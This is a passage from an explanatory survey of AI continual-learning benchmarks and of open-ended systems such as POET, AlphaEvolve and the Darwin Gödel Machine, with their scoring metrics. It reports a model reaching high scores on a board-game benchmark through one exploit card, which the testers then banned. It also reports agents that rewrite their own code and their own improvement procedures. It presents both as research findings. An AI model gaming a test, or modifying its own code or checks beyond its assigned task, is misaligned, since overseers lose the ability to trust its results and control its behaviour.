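More expensive models didn't reliably learn more. Gemini 3 Flash gained more than twice as much from experience as Gemini 3.1 Pro, at half the cost. This supports Asawa's distinction between capability and learning.

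Asawa and colleagues also conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, and for the notepads with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad's gain was 9.4%, against 6.2% for the full history. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain was about the same as the full history's. The figures differ slightly on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where Mem0's gain is higher, at 22.4% against 18.9%. The margins of error are too wide for these exceptions to mean much.

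Memory sometimes made performance worse. In the poker task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard betting unit) over 120 hands without memory and 340 with the full history, but only 115 with notes it wrote itself. The opponents change style several times, so a note that was right about one opponent could lose it chips against the next. Asawa and colleagues say that memory systems often introduce false generalisations and stale beliefs.

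Some failures had little to do with storage. In one cohort study, an agent had to estimate survival for groups of patients, including 28 groups that the current data didn't identify. It had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies, but decided those groups "don't apply here" and gave all 28 the same estimate. In the sales task, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and lowered its forecast to about 228 a year. One round later, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast that sales would rise from 321 in 2036 to 580 in 2040. The agent was partly guessing, because its only feedback was a single score for 75 forecasts.

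A system can also have a high gain and still perform poorly. On the cohort studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes had the largest gain of any system but the lowest reward. It began far below the benchmark's simple baseline and improved to only moderately below it. Asawa therefore recommends looking at reward, gain and cost together.

The benchmark also divides gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change in the task, when the system has only earlier experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the other problems. Full history and Claude Code were the most plastic, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes was the most stable. The evidence about stability is limited because a series contains few such changes. The database changes only once, so each run measures stability on only one question.

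In late November, the newest models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard were still Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, both from spring 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could do.

### Controlling what carries over

In Continual Learning Bench, the tasks share a structure that experts think a system should be able to use. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) varies how the tasks are related. In its compositional streams, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones. For example, an early coding task might be to write a function that tidies up dates, and a later one to sort invoices by date. In its naive streams, work from one task may or may not help with another. If a memory system helps on a compositional stream but not on a naive one, it is probably reusing earlier work, not just benefiting from more text in its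 context.

AgentCL covers coding, research tasks that require searching documents, and language reasoning. Shu and colleagues report results for a first pass through a stream of tasks, a second pass, and held-out tasks from outside the stream. Roughly, the first pass tests plasticity, which is whether the agent learns things that help with later tasks. The second tests stability, which is whether the agent can still use what it learned after working on the other tasks. The held-out tasks test generalisation.

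The memory designs scored almost the same on naive streams, but their scores differed more on compositional streams. Memory usually helped only a little on naive streams and held-out tasks, and sometimes made the agent worse. Shu and colleagues examined this with their memory system, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable. These results suggest that today's agents can look up an old solution when a new task needs it, but that writing fifty programs this way doesn't make them much better at programming.

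*ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains, in order of increasing difficulty. Working through them in sequence generally improved performance, but the gains varied widely by model and domain. A single score for "continual learning" may therefore hide these differences.

### Long-term memory in a definition of AGI

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues measure general intelligence in AI by scoring ten areas of human cognitive ability, each worth 10% of the total. One of these is long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it.

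This area has three parts, worth 10 points in total. Associative memory (4 points) links pieces of information, such as a face and a name, and includes remembering a user's preferences. Meaningful memory (3 points) keeps the gist of an experience. For example, a tester might ask a model to summarise the end of a draft novel it read the day before. Verbatim memory (3 points) keeps exact details, such as an address from earlier in the day.

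GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on every part. GPT-5 was a far more capable model, but its extra capability made no difference here.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises how this zero counts towards the total. A system with 90% for processing speed and 0% for memory storage would still get 9 of the 20 points for the two areas. Reynolds doubts that a system which can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same memory scores but considers ways of combining them with the other scores so that strength in one area can't make up for a severe weakness in another. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. Scores of 90, 90 and 0 have an ordinary average of 60 but a geometric mean of 0.

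That rule seems too harsh, since some people with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation. But the equal weights seem too generous for judging whether an AI could replace an employee, because memory affects almost everything an employee does.

The zero also depends on what testers count as the system. Reynolds says that current models "fake persistence" with huge context windows or external retrieval. A late-2026 agent with a notes file could probably give yesterday's address, but that would show only that it can recall information.

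### Getting better at a board game

The best evidence on how well the newest models learn through practice comes from *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. Agents repeatedly play the opening section of a card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. Each agent gets the rules and normally plays ten games, taking notes as it goes. Its score, out of 21 objectives, is the better result from its last two games. The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come through notes and summaries of earlier play.

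Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that models did not improve even over 30 games. Newer models scored higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

The agents kept making basic mistakes. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to damage, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5. The agents also tried few decks, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. Poor notes didn't fully explain these mistakes, since a guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives to the agents' scores. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more.

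The result changed within months, when Astra's scores jumped in September because it worked out how to use one powerful card to avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card, reasoning that the test should measure broader learning than the discovery of "one weird trick". That seems sensible, though learning a game often consists of discovering such tricks.

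Epoch AI now also measures how much practice helps. It compares an agent's score after eight practice games with its score in a separate run of only two games, both of which count. In July, the difference was either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

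This is a serious problem for anyone who took the July result as proof that models with frozen weights can't learn on the job. It also fits what Patel's critics expected, which was that better use of notes would help a lot. But ten games provide much less experience than a career does. Epoch AI earlier tried runs of 18 games and dropped them because the extra practice made little difference, although the latest models weren't out yet.

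The comparison with people is rough. Epoch AI recruited 15 people from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out early. For people, it measures learning as the difference in score between their first two games and their last two. They knew the early games wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard to score in them, which would exaggerate their improvement. But Epoch AI read the records of their games and saw nobody disregarding their score in the early ones.

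Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the test, thought the test might still underestimate AI. The auditors found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant stories, and suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. An employer would probably agree, but a researcher studying the most a model could learn would want to try the auditors' suggestion.

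### Longer streams and human learners

Each series in Continual Learning Bench contains 12 to 120 problems. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may last much longer, but longer tests cost more and are harder to validate. Length also affects which method looks best. Asawa suggested in his talk that the benchmark may have been too short to expose the limits of keeping everything in context.

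The choice of tasks probably favours notes and retrieval too. A system can write down in one sentence that electronics prices are in cents, or that an opponent never folds, but it would be much harder to write down what an experienced video editor knows about timing. Asawa and colleagues also haven't yet tested methods that update weights, so their results can't show whether some skills require weight updates.

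Learning is also hard to measure in strong models, because a system that already does a task well has little left to learn. Asawa and colleagues tried to avoid this by hiding structure that a model couldn't know from training. The coding task does this less reliably, because its bugs come from two public software projects whose code may well have been in the training data. Four of the 12 systems did worse on that task with experience than without it. In the board game, an agent that started with 19 of the 21 objectives could gain at most two more.

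Some newer tests run longer. *SCLATE* (2026) simulates days or weeks of an agent's work and compares ten models across three harnesses and several memory systems. The models differed widely in how well they used the same memory, so testers need to evaluate the model, harness and memory system together. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) simulates office work with almost 24,000 files and 19 applications. In its main setting, an agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, so an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later levels, where it might have shown what it had learned. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether agents that run machine-learning experiments get better from one research problem to the next.

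Without human results, it is hard to know what a good score would be. Nobody could reach 100% on Continual Learning Bench, so the top gain of 25.4% is not necessarily poor. A perfect score on the database task would require answering all 40 questions correctly without a single query, including the first question, when the system has never seen the database. A perfect score on the coding task would require fixing every bug in one step. A good human analyst might gain 30% or 80%. Snorkel AI is still measuring human performance on some of the tasks.

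Epoch AI's players provide a better comparison, but they could spend at most 60 hours on the game, or about a week and a half of full-time work. A new employee may still be learning the basics of the job at that stage.

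## What makes a process open-ended, and do current AI systems qualify?

An open-ended process has to keep producing new things as well as keep learning. An agent could learn forever without producing anything new if it just cycled through the same strategies, as Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*.

The idea of open-endedness comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers simulate living things on computers. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), these researchers wanted to reproduce the unlimited novelty of biological evolution. Evolution has produced novelty for billions of years, partly because it creates new challenges along with new solutions. *Enhanced POET* (2020) gives the example of leaves on trees, which are food for any animal that can reach them. Giraffes and caterpillars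 are two solutions to the problem of reaching the leaves.

Simulated evolution has mostly stalled. Its creatures typically live in a small world and have nothing left to adapt to once they have mastered it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) still describes building a credibly open-ended artificial system as an open problem. One response is to automate the search for better worlds. Sakana AI's ASAL system uses an AI model that can interpret images to search for simulations that keep producing states unlike their earlier ones.

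### How a goal can get in the way

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued that a fixed objective can block discovery. The steps towards a great solution often look nothing like it, so a search that keeps only what resembles the goal discards those steps.

Their main example was Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. Visitors looked at a set of images, picked the ones they liked and got random variations on them. They could publish the results for other people to develop. One image of a car descended from a frog, which descended from an eye, which descended from a face. Someone who wanted a car and kept only the most car-like images would presumably have discarded the face.

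Some experimental evidence supports this. Earle and colleagues cite a study that tried and failed to re-evolve known Picbreeder images by setting them as targets. But they also cite work in which gradient descent reproduced such images well once researchers had fixed the network's structure. The obstacle therefore seems to be a goal combined with a search that selects only for small, visible improvements. Sakana AI's anecdote about a botanist who discovered liquid crystals while studying carrots is weaker evidence. It shows that unplanned discoveries happen, but not how often a plan would have done better.

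Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. Suppose the software is evolving robots to escape from a maze, and the exit is just behind the wall of a dead end. A search that rewards closeness to the exit will fill the dead end with robots. Novelty search instead records where each robot stops and calculates

novelty = average distance to the *k* nearest earlier stopping points

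With *k* = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its three nearest predecessors scores 2. One that stops in an empty corridor, 10, 11 and 12 metres from its three nearest, scores 11. The software breeds new robots from the high scorers. Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, stopping there scores close to zero, so the robots spread into other corridors, including ones that at first lead away from the exit.

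This works in a maze because the number of places to go is limited. In an open field, the robots could keep finding new places to stop forever. Stanley and Lehman therefore wanted some notion of interestingness to guide the search, which raises the question of who decides what is interesting.

### A definition that depends on the observer

Hughes and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, answered that question by building an observer into their definition. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as images, proofs or strategies for a game. The observer sees them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

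- Novelty: whichever t and T we choose, some later artefact T′ is harder to predict, so L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more of the history makes any given artefact easier to predict, so L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

The table below applies this to four processes. Errors are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single coin flip. The figures for the research field are invented.

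| Process | Artefact 10, after seeing 5 | Artefact 20, after seeing 5 | Artefact 20, after seeing 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise: 8 coin flips each time | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Repeating pattern: 10 random 8-flip strings, over and over | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Growing noise: artefact *n* is *n* coin flips | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| A healthy research field | 6 | 14 | 9 |

Random noise fails the novelty condition because its strings, though all different, don't get harder to predict. The repeating pattern also fails it, since nothing in the pattern surprises the observer after one full cycle. Growing noise does keep getting harder to predict, but studying it doesn't help the observer predict what comes next. Only the research field meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who knows Newton's mechanics and finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder and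 modern particle physics harder still, though reading each set of papers makes the next easier to predict.

The learnability condition is too strict if taken literally, because a single confusing paper that made later ones harder to predict would disqualify a whole field. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version that only requires such setbacks to be unlikely.

Observers can disagree about whether a process is open-ended. Expert Go players could learn from each version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and still lose to the next one, so for them its training was open-ended. It would not be open-ended for an average player, who would eventually stop understanding its moves, or for an observer who already knew perfect play and would never see anything new.

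Whether a system counts as open-ended can also change with time. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variations, kept acquiring new skills for about a month before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that language models trained on fixed data are not open-ended, because an observer who had learned everything in the data would eventually stop being surprised. That is probably true, but no human could be that observer. The paper treats people as the most important observers, and concedes that a model may appear open-ended to them because human memory is limited. It also accepts that a model could keep recombining ideas in its context window if something outside the model checked which combinations were valid. The argument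 is therefore much weaker against a model in a good harness than against a model on its own.

### Does superhuman intelligence require open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues define artificial superhuman intelligence as AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that human societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an AI that surpasses people must be capable of it too. They doubt that more human writing would provide this ability. An inventor has to keep adjusting to what has already been tried, and people rarely write that process down in full.

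If the "wide range of tasks" includes advancing science indefinitely, the conclusion that superhuman intelligence must be open-ended follows almost by definition, but it doesn't follow from superhuman skill alone. If DeepMind had frozen the best version of AlphaGo, the program would have kept beating people without developing new strategies. Similarly, an AI with a fixed set of superhuman skills in medicine, law and programming would meet the definition of superhuman intelligence without being open-ended.

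The weaker claim that developers need an open-ended process to create such a system is more plausible. AlphaGo, for example, surpassed human players by playing new games against itself. Hughes and colleagues claim only that nobody is likely to collect a sufficient fixed dataset efficiently in advance, not that such a dataset is impossible.

The learnability condition is also a problem for the argument. If an AI made discoveries that no human could follow, it would not be open-ended for human observers, but it would hardly be less intelligent. Hughes and colleagues accept that such an AI would not be open-ended for humans, and treat this as a reason to build systems that can explain themselves. That is a good reason to want a superhuman AI to be open-ended, but it doesn't show that an AI must be open-ended to be superhuman.

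### Generate, evaluate, archive, select

Most attempts to build an open-ended system use a similar loop. The software generates a candidate, evaluates it, adds it to an archive if it is good or different enough, and picks a candidate from the archive to build on next.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) used the loop to create problems as well as solutions. POET makes small changes to obstacle courses in a two-dimensional world and trains a simulated two-legged walker on each course. It occasionally moves a walker to a different course, in case skills from one help on another. According to Hughes and colleagues, after billions of simulated steps POET had walkers that could cross courses too hard for direct training, which is good evidence for the value of stepping stones. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stall once its walkers can cross every terrain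 its software can represent.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026), and typically also provides the evaluator, the code that scores each attempt (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Language models propose changes to programs from an archive, and the best working versions go back into it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to keep the archive varied: evolving separate populations, or keeping the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

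The results have been useful. The *AlphaEvolve* paper reports improvements on the best known methods for 14 matrix-multiplication problems. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices normally takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. For matrices of complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. It also sped up one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, according to VentureBeat. Google Cloud, which sells access to the system, says the payments company Klarna used it to train its models twice as fast.

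But AlphaEvolve looks for better answers to questions that people give it. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes some minimum number of multiplications, and once a program finds a method that reaches this minimum, it can't reduce the number further. Defining the question can also take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

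The Darwin Gödel Machine works on its own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, test each change instead. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a harness around a language model with frozen weights. Each iteration has four steps:

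1. The software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies records of its own attempts at coding problems and proposes a new feature.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which creates a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, among other things, to replace a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

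The archive kept two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent that had scored lower than their own parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, or had the original agent make all the changes, the results were worse. The improvements also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the problems with the evolved harness and 19% with the original one.

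This is strong evidence that a system can improve its own tools, but weaker evidence of open-endedness. Expert teams had already built better agents, so the discoveries were new to the system but probably not to the field.

| System | What it produced | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Obstacle courses, and walkers that could cross them | The two-dimensional world, the walking task and the range of possible terrain |
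| AlphaEvolve | Improved methods for 14 matrix problems, and faster AI training | Usually the problem, the starting program and the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent that went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | The tests, the language model, and the rules for archiving and selection |

All three seem to be finitely open-ended at best. Zhang and colleagues say that in a truly open-ended process the tasks would evolve along with the agents, as they do in POET.

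### The successors of 2026

Newer systems have removed some of these limits. *Hyperagents* (2026) observes that the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors get better at improving themselves only within coding. The system in *Hyperagents* can also rewrite its own improvement procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this approach has led to gains across different domains and calls the resulting systems "fully open-ended". That label is too strong, because a system that can rewrite its improvement procedure may still run out of improvements, especially on tasks with a maximum score.

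Other successors have made the loop cheaper or more flexible. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. EvoX changes its search strategy during a run.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs from four such agents, including EvoX, on 16 problems in mathematics and programming. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the agent added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. That share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

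This looks like a search repeating itself, though part of it has more ordinary explanations. Human programmers also restore deleted lines after failed experiments. And as a run goes on, there are more deleted lines to match, so some growth is expected even if the system can still produce many new ideas.

In another, more worrying test, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and used an ordinary optimisation method to adjust only the numbers in them. With only 24 trials per program, this matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. On one geometry problem, the evolutionary run ended with a score of 0.521, while adjusting an earlier program gave 0.886. Many of the later "discoveries" were apparently just better settings for ideas already present in earlier programs. However, each run lasted only 100 steps, and the language models were older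 or smaller than the best of late 2026.

### Do language models all have the same ideas?

These loops depend on language models for new ideas, so it matters whether the models' ideas are varied enough. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models with 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

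When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is much too easy, because two answers to the same request will share a topic, a language and probably a length even if their ideas have nothing in common. They found that answers to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the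 original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the first comparison suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

The metaphors are easier to interpret than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 more recent models, and 80.5% compared it to a river. In the answers from 43 of the original models, the figure was 90.2%. Many rarer comparisons also appeared, including a glacier and a calligrapher, but most of these came from models that had offered several metaphors to choose from. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but nobody knows how often they would do so in this experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online for metaphors, but suspected that language models had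 written most of the submissions.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show that a model runs out of ideas. Each answer came from a fresh session, so the model had no record of having already written about a river 30 times. The experiment measures which answer a model gives most often, whereas open-endedness depends on what it can produce when given what came before.

Changing the prompt can change a model's most common answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling images, one measure of variety more than tripled. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such prompting clearly makes text more varied, but it may not produce many more ideas.

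Training could be part of the cause. Suppose a model compares time to a river in half its answers, and raters slightly prefer those answers. If each round of training doubles the odds of that comparison, its share rises to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, even though the raters didn't dislike the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues found some evidence of a related problem. When they collected 25 human judgements on each example, the models that developers use to score answers matched those judgements less well where people's tastes differed. Schaeffer and colleagues fairly object that the study never showed that changing a model's training would restore variety.

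### Two thousand sessions without a goal

Earle and colleagues ran a more direct test by rebuilding Picbreeder with AI agents in place of people. In each session, an agent saw 100 images from a shared archive and chose one to develop, or started from scratch. It then picked its favourites from 15 variations in each of 20 generations, and published one image with a title. The agents had no assigned target. Each experiment lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it six times. They mostly used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

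The next table compares the resulting archives with the human one. The first score reflects how well the images cover a list of 1,824 everyday objects, and the other two reflect how widely the images vary in appearance and in subject.

| Who made the choices | Recognisable objects | Variety in appearance | Variety in subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| AI agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
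| AI agents, with 25% of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| AI agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Chance alone | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, agents left to themselves made recognisable images, but with hardly more variety than chance would have produced. They kept returning to the same few foxes and fishbones. When the researchers let agents see more of the current session, some runs filled up with near-identical soda cans viewed from above. Sakana AI explains that people were better at recognising a lucky accident, refining it and then making a larger leap. The agents often noticed interesting patterns too, but tended to get stuck on them.

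Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities closed most of the gap, and they matched people on variety of subject. This is encouraging, but the score overstates their variety. Between 10% and 20% of the images in those archives were busy grey patterns that nobody could interpret. The researchers calculated the score from captions written by an AI model, which probably described many of these patterns differently. That would have made meaningless images look like a wide range of subjects.

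Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model from the same family, did worse and focused too narrowly on perfecting its images, though a stronger model might still do better. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the agents. Picbreeder probably had thousands of human users with different tastes, whereas the basic experiment used copies of a single model. Each session also began with a new copy with no memory of earlier sessions, so an agent could publish a fox without knowing that dozens had already been published, unless some of them were among the 100 images on display.

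## How can open-endedness be scored when there is no finish line?

Open-endedness is hard to score because a fixed target makes the task finite, but without a target, noise can score well. In the AI Picbreeder archives, for example, grey patterns probably inflated the variety scores.

Suppose a program designs paper aeroplanes, and its owner wants to know whether it will keep producing new ideas. If she scores it by how far its best plane flies, it will refine one long-range glider until the glider flies about as far as folded paper can, and the score will stop rising.

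So she scores each design by how much its creases differ from those of every earlier design. Crumpling the sheet now scores higher than folding it. No two crumpled sheets have the same creases, so the program can keep producing them forever and get a high score for each, even though nobody would want to see more than one or two.

Researchers have tried several ways to score open-endedness without a finish line, but they haven't settled exactly what they are trying to measure. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that there is still no full consensus on how to define open-ended evolution.

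### Counting what survives

One approach from artificial life is to count only novelties that last. Most mutations disappear quickly, so one that persists and spreads is probably useful to the organisms that carry it. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, built a test on this idea. It uses three evolutionary activity statistics, which Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, defines for species:

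- Diversity is the number of species alive at a given time.
- Mean cumulative activity is a measure of lasting success. The software adds up each species' population over its lifetime, after subtracting what luck alone would produce, and averages the totals over all species.
- New activity is the number of species whose activity has just passed a threshold, divided by diversity.

Researchers estimate the effect of luck by running a neutral shadow, a copy of the simulation with natural selection switched off. Standish's version assigns the same population changes to species at random, so in the long run every species does about as well as the average. In Ecolab, a simulated ecology, a species with activity above 50 had very probably done better than luck alone would explain, so 50 became the threshold. If 40 species are alive and 2 of them pass 50 in one time step, new activity is 2 ÷ 40,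 or 0.05.

For paper aeroplanes, each design would be a species whose population is the number of people folding it. A crumpled sheet would score zero because nobody would copy it.

Standish ran Ecolab at different mutation rates and compared the results with the fossil record since the Cambrian period.

| System | Diversity | Mean cumulative activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecolab, low mutation | Constant | Keeps growing | None |
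| Ecolab, medium mutation | Bounded | Bounded | Continues |
| Ecolab, high mutation | Bounded | None | None |
| Fossil record | Keeps growing | Positive | Continues |

According to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), evolution counts as unbounded if new activity never stops and either diversity or mean cumulative activity keeps growing. Ecolab, an artificial world, fails this test at every setting. With little mutation, the same species survive indefinitely and accumulate activity, but nothing new happens, while with a lot of mutation, species disappear too quickly to accumulate much activity. Echo and Tierra, two better-known artificial worlds, also failed, but the fossil record passes.

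Nature may pass tests of open-endedness partly because of geography. The number of species on a landmass grows more slowly than its area, roughly as area to the power of 0.3. If one supercontinent splits into six equal, isolated pieces, the total number of species should therefore rise by a factor of 6 × (1/6)^0.3, or about 3.5. Standish calculates that the breakup of Pangaea could explain a significant fraction of the growth in diversity since the Permian period, though he calls this a rough estimate.

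The test is also easier to pass than it looks. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, a response to Bedau and colleagues, Maley built a series of toy models and eventually got one to show unbounded activity. Maley found this success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than these statistics measure.

Another weakness is that a species can build up activity just by surviving. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), which studies evolution in a simulated world of moving matter, therefore adds a second measure that rises only when a component's share of the population is growing. But two old strains that kept taking turns as the most common could presumably still score, because one of them would always be gaining. Researchers also have to choose what to count. A gene can outlast many species, so counting genes may give a different result from counting species.

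### Problems created and solved

*Enhanced POET*, a successor to the system that breeds obstacle courses along with simulated walkers to cross them, introduced a different count. Its name is ANNECS, for the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

1. When the software creates the course, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far, including retired ones.
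2. Some walker eventually learns to cross it.

The first condition rules out courses that existing walkers can already handle, and the second rules out impossible ones. To choose the most novel courses, the system ranks the walkers on each one. A walker that holds one leg high ranks last on flat ground, where the habit wastes energy, but first on ground with tall stumps. A course is novel if its ranking differs a lot from the rankings on the courses most like it. Extra bumps that don't change the ranking add no novelty, however unusual they look. In the original POET's world, this method took about 82% more computation than the hand-made measure of novelty it replaced, but it could work in almost any domain.

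Over five runs, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, because its software could draw only a few types of obstacle. Enhanced POET, which could draw almost any landscape, was still adding to its count at 60,000 iterations, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The later courses were also hard to learn by other methods. The researchers tested this on 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of the runs, giving the other methods the same amount of computing. Training directly on a course, or on a version that started flat and gradually became the full course, worked for early courses but did much worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

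*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) is too generous in taking a rising ANNECS count as a sign that a system is continually producing novel and interesting environments. For example, a program could set itself addition problems, each one digit longer than the last. If its learner needed a little practice with every new length, the count would rise forever, even though the longer problems would teach nothing interesting about addition.

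The ANNECS count can even penalise a good learner. Enhanced POET's walkers tended to specialise in particular kinds of terrain. If one of them had instead learned on the second day to cross anything physically crossable, no later course would have been hard enough to count, and ANNECS would have stopped rising.

### Filling a grid

Quality-diversity methods look for many different solutions, each as good as possible. The owner of the aeroplane program could draw a grid with three wing widths and three nose weights and keep the best flyer in each of its nine cells. In 2015, Justin Pugh and colleagues proposed scoring such a collection by adding up its contents:

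QD-score = sum of the quality of the best design in each filled cell

If four cells hold planes that fly 12, 9, 5 and 4 metres, the score is the total, 30. Improving the best plane to 13 metres adds 1. A plane that flies only 3 metres adds 3 if its cell was empty, so the program gets credit for exploring as well as refining. Crumpling no longer raises the score much, because the grid ignores creases and crumpled sheets can fill only a few cells.

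Filling a grid can be very useful. Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2015) gave a six-legged robot a collection of about 13,000 ways to walk. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot found a working gait in less than two minutes.

But the grid has a finite number of cells, which limits the score. If no paper plane can fly more than 60 metres, the score for nine cells can never exceed 9 × 60, or 540. Dividing the grid into 900 cells would raise the limit a hundredfold, but the program could then collect points for gliders that differ by a millimetre. When Pugh and colleagues used the score to compare search methods in simulated mazes, the results also depended on how closely the axes matched the quality they wanted. *Enhanced POET* adds that quality-diversity methods don't keep inventing new problems, so a high QD-score is better evidence of variety than of open-endedness.

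### Asking a judge

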